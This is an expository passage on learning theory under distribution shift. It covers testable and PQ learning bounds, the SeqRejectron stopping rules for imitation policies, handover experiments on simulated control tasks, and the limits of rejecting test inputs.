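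Without a shift, the guarantee is still twice the best error, but the task is now formally at least as hard as agnostic learning. Stavropoulos uses a recent result that turns any efficient method for achieving $e_0(h)\le\varepsilon$ into an efficient agnostic learner with excess error of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$. Lower bounds for agnostic learning therefore apply. For halfspaces in $k$ dimensions with normally distributed training inputs, testable learning takes time $k^{\Omega(1/\varepsilon)}$ for algorithms that use the data only through approximate averages, which include gradient descent and moment matching. This lower bound did not follow from the older definition, because fast algorithms can learn these halfspaces to within a constant factor of the best error. The best known algorithm for testable learning takes time $k^{1/\varepsilon^2}$, up to constants and logarithms in the exponent.

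The amount of data needed depends on the Rademacher complexity of the class, which measures how well its members can fit random labels on $m$ inputs. If this complexity is at most $\varepsilon$ at sample size $m$, then, up to a factor polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, $m$ samples suffice for an error of order $\varepsilon$. If it is above a constant times $\varepsilon$, the learner needs at least order $\sqrt m$ samples, even when the class fits the training labels perfectly. An ordinary agnostic learner can need far fewer samples because it does not have to check the test inputs.

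### Stopping an imitating policy

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning to policies. The learner has an expert's recorded states and actions from a training environment, but only the states the same expert visited in a test environment, whose dynamics may differ arbitrarily. For example, a company may have full steering data from one city but only dashcam videos from another.

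The learner returns a policy and a rule for stopping partway through a trajectory. Completeness means that the rule stops the policy in at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of runs in the training environment. Soundness means that in the test environment, the policy's expected cost before stopping exceeds the expert's by at most $\varepsilon$ when the same rule is applied to the expert.

The first case is a deterministic expert from a finite class $\Pi$ of deterministic policies. The algorithm, SeqRejectron, keeps every policy that agrees with all the recorded actions. It picks one as the base policy and a few others as validators. It follows the base policy until some validator would act differently, then stops.

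The learner cannot use all the remaining policies as validators, because some would raise false alarms in the training environment. It needs a small set that rarely lets the base policy continue past its first departure from the expert. The learner doesn't know which remaining policy is the expert, so the set has to work for each of them.

$K$ validators are enough to keep the chance of stopping too late below $1/K$. If an opponent draws the expert from some probability distribution over the remaining policies, and the learner draws $K$ validators from the same distribution, then by symmetry all $K+1$ policies are equally likely to be the first to disagree with the base policy. The chance that the expert is strictly first is therefore at most $1/(K+1)$. By the minimax theorem, the learner has a single random way of choosing validators that achieves this bound against every expert, on average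 over the recorded test trajectories.

These trajectories come from the expert and not from the learner, but this does not matter. Until the base policy first departs from the expert, both visit the same states. If the learner stops before then, it has caused no extra cost. With $m$ labelled and $n$ unlabelled trajectories and a total cost of at most 1, the guarantees are, up to constants and a factor for the confidence level,

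$$\text{stopping rate in training}\lesssim\frac{K\log|\Pi|}{m},\qquad\text{excess cost in test}\lesssim\frac1K+\frac{K\log|\Pi|}{n}.$$

More validators make late stops rarer and false alarms more common. The best compromise needs on the order of $\log|\Pi|/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories of each kind, with no separate dependence on the horizon. Behaviour cloning without a shift needs on the order of $\log|\Pi|/\varepsilon$. With a million policies and a million trajectories of each kind, the full theorem bounds the late-stop and false-alarm rates by 0.14 at 95% confidence. Running Rejectron separately at every step would require $H^2$ times as much data, but would need only a standard learning algorithm as a subroutine.

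### Experts that randomise

Two stochastic policies may differ slightly in every state without ever clearly disagreeing. For such policies, SeqRejectron sums the squared Hellinger distances between the base policy's action probabilities and each validator's, and stops when any of these sums exceeds a threshold. In general, the guarantee then needs on the order of $\log|\Pi|/\varepsilon^4$ labelled trajectories.

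Goel and colleagues also prove that a proper learner, whose base policy must belong to the class, needs at least order $\log|\Pi|/\varepsilon^3$ samples, even for a single step. In their construction, the test environment consists of $d$ states that together make up about $2\varepsilon$ of the training distribution. A learner that stops in at most $\varepsilon$ of training runs must act in at least half of these states. In each state the expert chooses between two actions, taking one of them with probability $1/2+4\varepsilon$.

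A learner that guesses the preferred action in every state loses about $4\varepsilon$ more than the expert per state, so even one that acts in only half of the states loses about $2\varepsilon$ more. Learning the preference reliably takes order $1/\varepsilon^2$ visits to each state, and a training run visits a given state with probability about $2\varepsilon/d$. The learner therefore needs order $d/\varepsilon^3$ training runs.

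The restriction to proper learners matters because a learner that repeated one recorded action in each state would choose the preferred action as often as the expert does, so it would need only one visit per state. Whether the true rate for proper learners is $1/\varepsilon^3$ or $1/\varepsilon^4$ remains open.

### Experts outside the class

If no policy in the class matches the expert, there may be no policy left that agrees with all the recordings. Goel and colleagues then let validators disagree with the recordings, at a penalty. Let $\Delta$ be the lowest value, over the deterministic policies in the class, of the probability of departing from a deterministic expert at least once in a trajectory, taking whichever environment is worse. With $K$ validators, a suitable penalty and unlimited data, their bounds on the stopping rate and the excess cost are both about

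$$4K\Delta+\frac2K.$$

Every validator may now be wrong about the expert, so adding validators causes false alarms that more data cannot remove. Choosing $K$ near $1/\sqrt\Delta$ makes both bounds of order $\sqrt\Delta$. If the best policy departs from the expert in one trajectory in 10,000 ($\Delta=0.0001$), the bounds are about 0.06, or 600 times $\Delta$. At $\Delta=0.01$ they are about 0.6 and guarantee very little.

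The same order holds if different experts produced the training and test trajectories. The example with ten medical conditions is a one-step case in which one expert labels the training patients and another labels the test patients. It shows that the square root is unavoidable when the experts differ.

### When declining does not help

All these methods need unlabelled data from the test distribution. For selective imitation, the expert must already have worked in the new environment, so the method cannot protect a first deployment. With a learned reward, developers can sample as many answers from an optimised policy as they like, but if they exclude the rejected answers and optimise again, the policy produces a new test distribution.

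The soundness condition for imitation doesn't count any loss after the policy stops. That is reasonable for a car that can pull over, but a walking robot that stops mid-stride may fall. Goel and colleagues therefore also analyse a version in which the expert takes over and finishes the task. This version assumes that an expert is always available and that the handover adds no loss.

They tested a practical approximation of this version on five simulated tasks. The third column shows how much of the gap between the cloned policy and the expert the combined policy closed in the test environment:

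| Task | Change in the test environment | Gap closed | Handovers in training environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% heavier | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber (Atari) | Harder game mode | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway (Atari) | Harder game mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders (Atari) | Harder game mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| Two-legged walker | Motors at 40% torque | 51% | 1.6% |

A policy that handed over control at the start of every test run would close the whole gap, so these figures do not show how much the learner can do alone. In the pendulum task, a single well-chosen validator disagreed with the cloned policy in 96% of test episodes. Simpler rules, such as stopping when enough of an ensemble disagrees, did about as well on the other four tasks. Handovers did not help when the walker was shoved once at the start, because the later states looked like those in training. In a variant of Space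 Invaders, handing over late was worse than not handing over at all.

The completeness conditions all allow the learner to reject almost everything after a large shift. In PQ learning, the test rejection rate is at most the training rejection rate plus the total variation distance between the input distributions. In the hospital example, where patients over eighty rise from 1% to 50%, that distance is 0.49. A learner allowed to reject 1% of training patients could reject everyone over eighty, which is half of the new hospital's patients. Requiring a lower training rejection rate would help, because no type of patient is more than 50 times as common in the test distribution as in training. At a training rate of 0.1%, the learner could reject at most 5% of test patients.

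Goel and colleagues prove a similar bound for imitation, using the distance between the expert's whole state trajectories in the two environments. This distance can be large even if each step is only slightly unusual. If every step has a 1% chance of reaching a kind of state that never occurs in training, most 100-step trajectories contain such a state, and the policy may stop in every trajectory that does.

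Refusals may also mostly affect one group, such as the older patients here. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against PQ learning in such cases and recommend either collecting more representative training data, even at greater expense, or not using machine learning.
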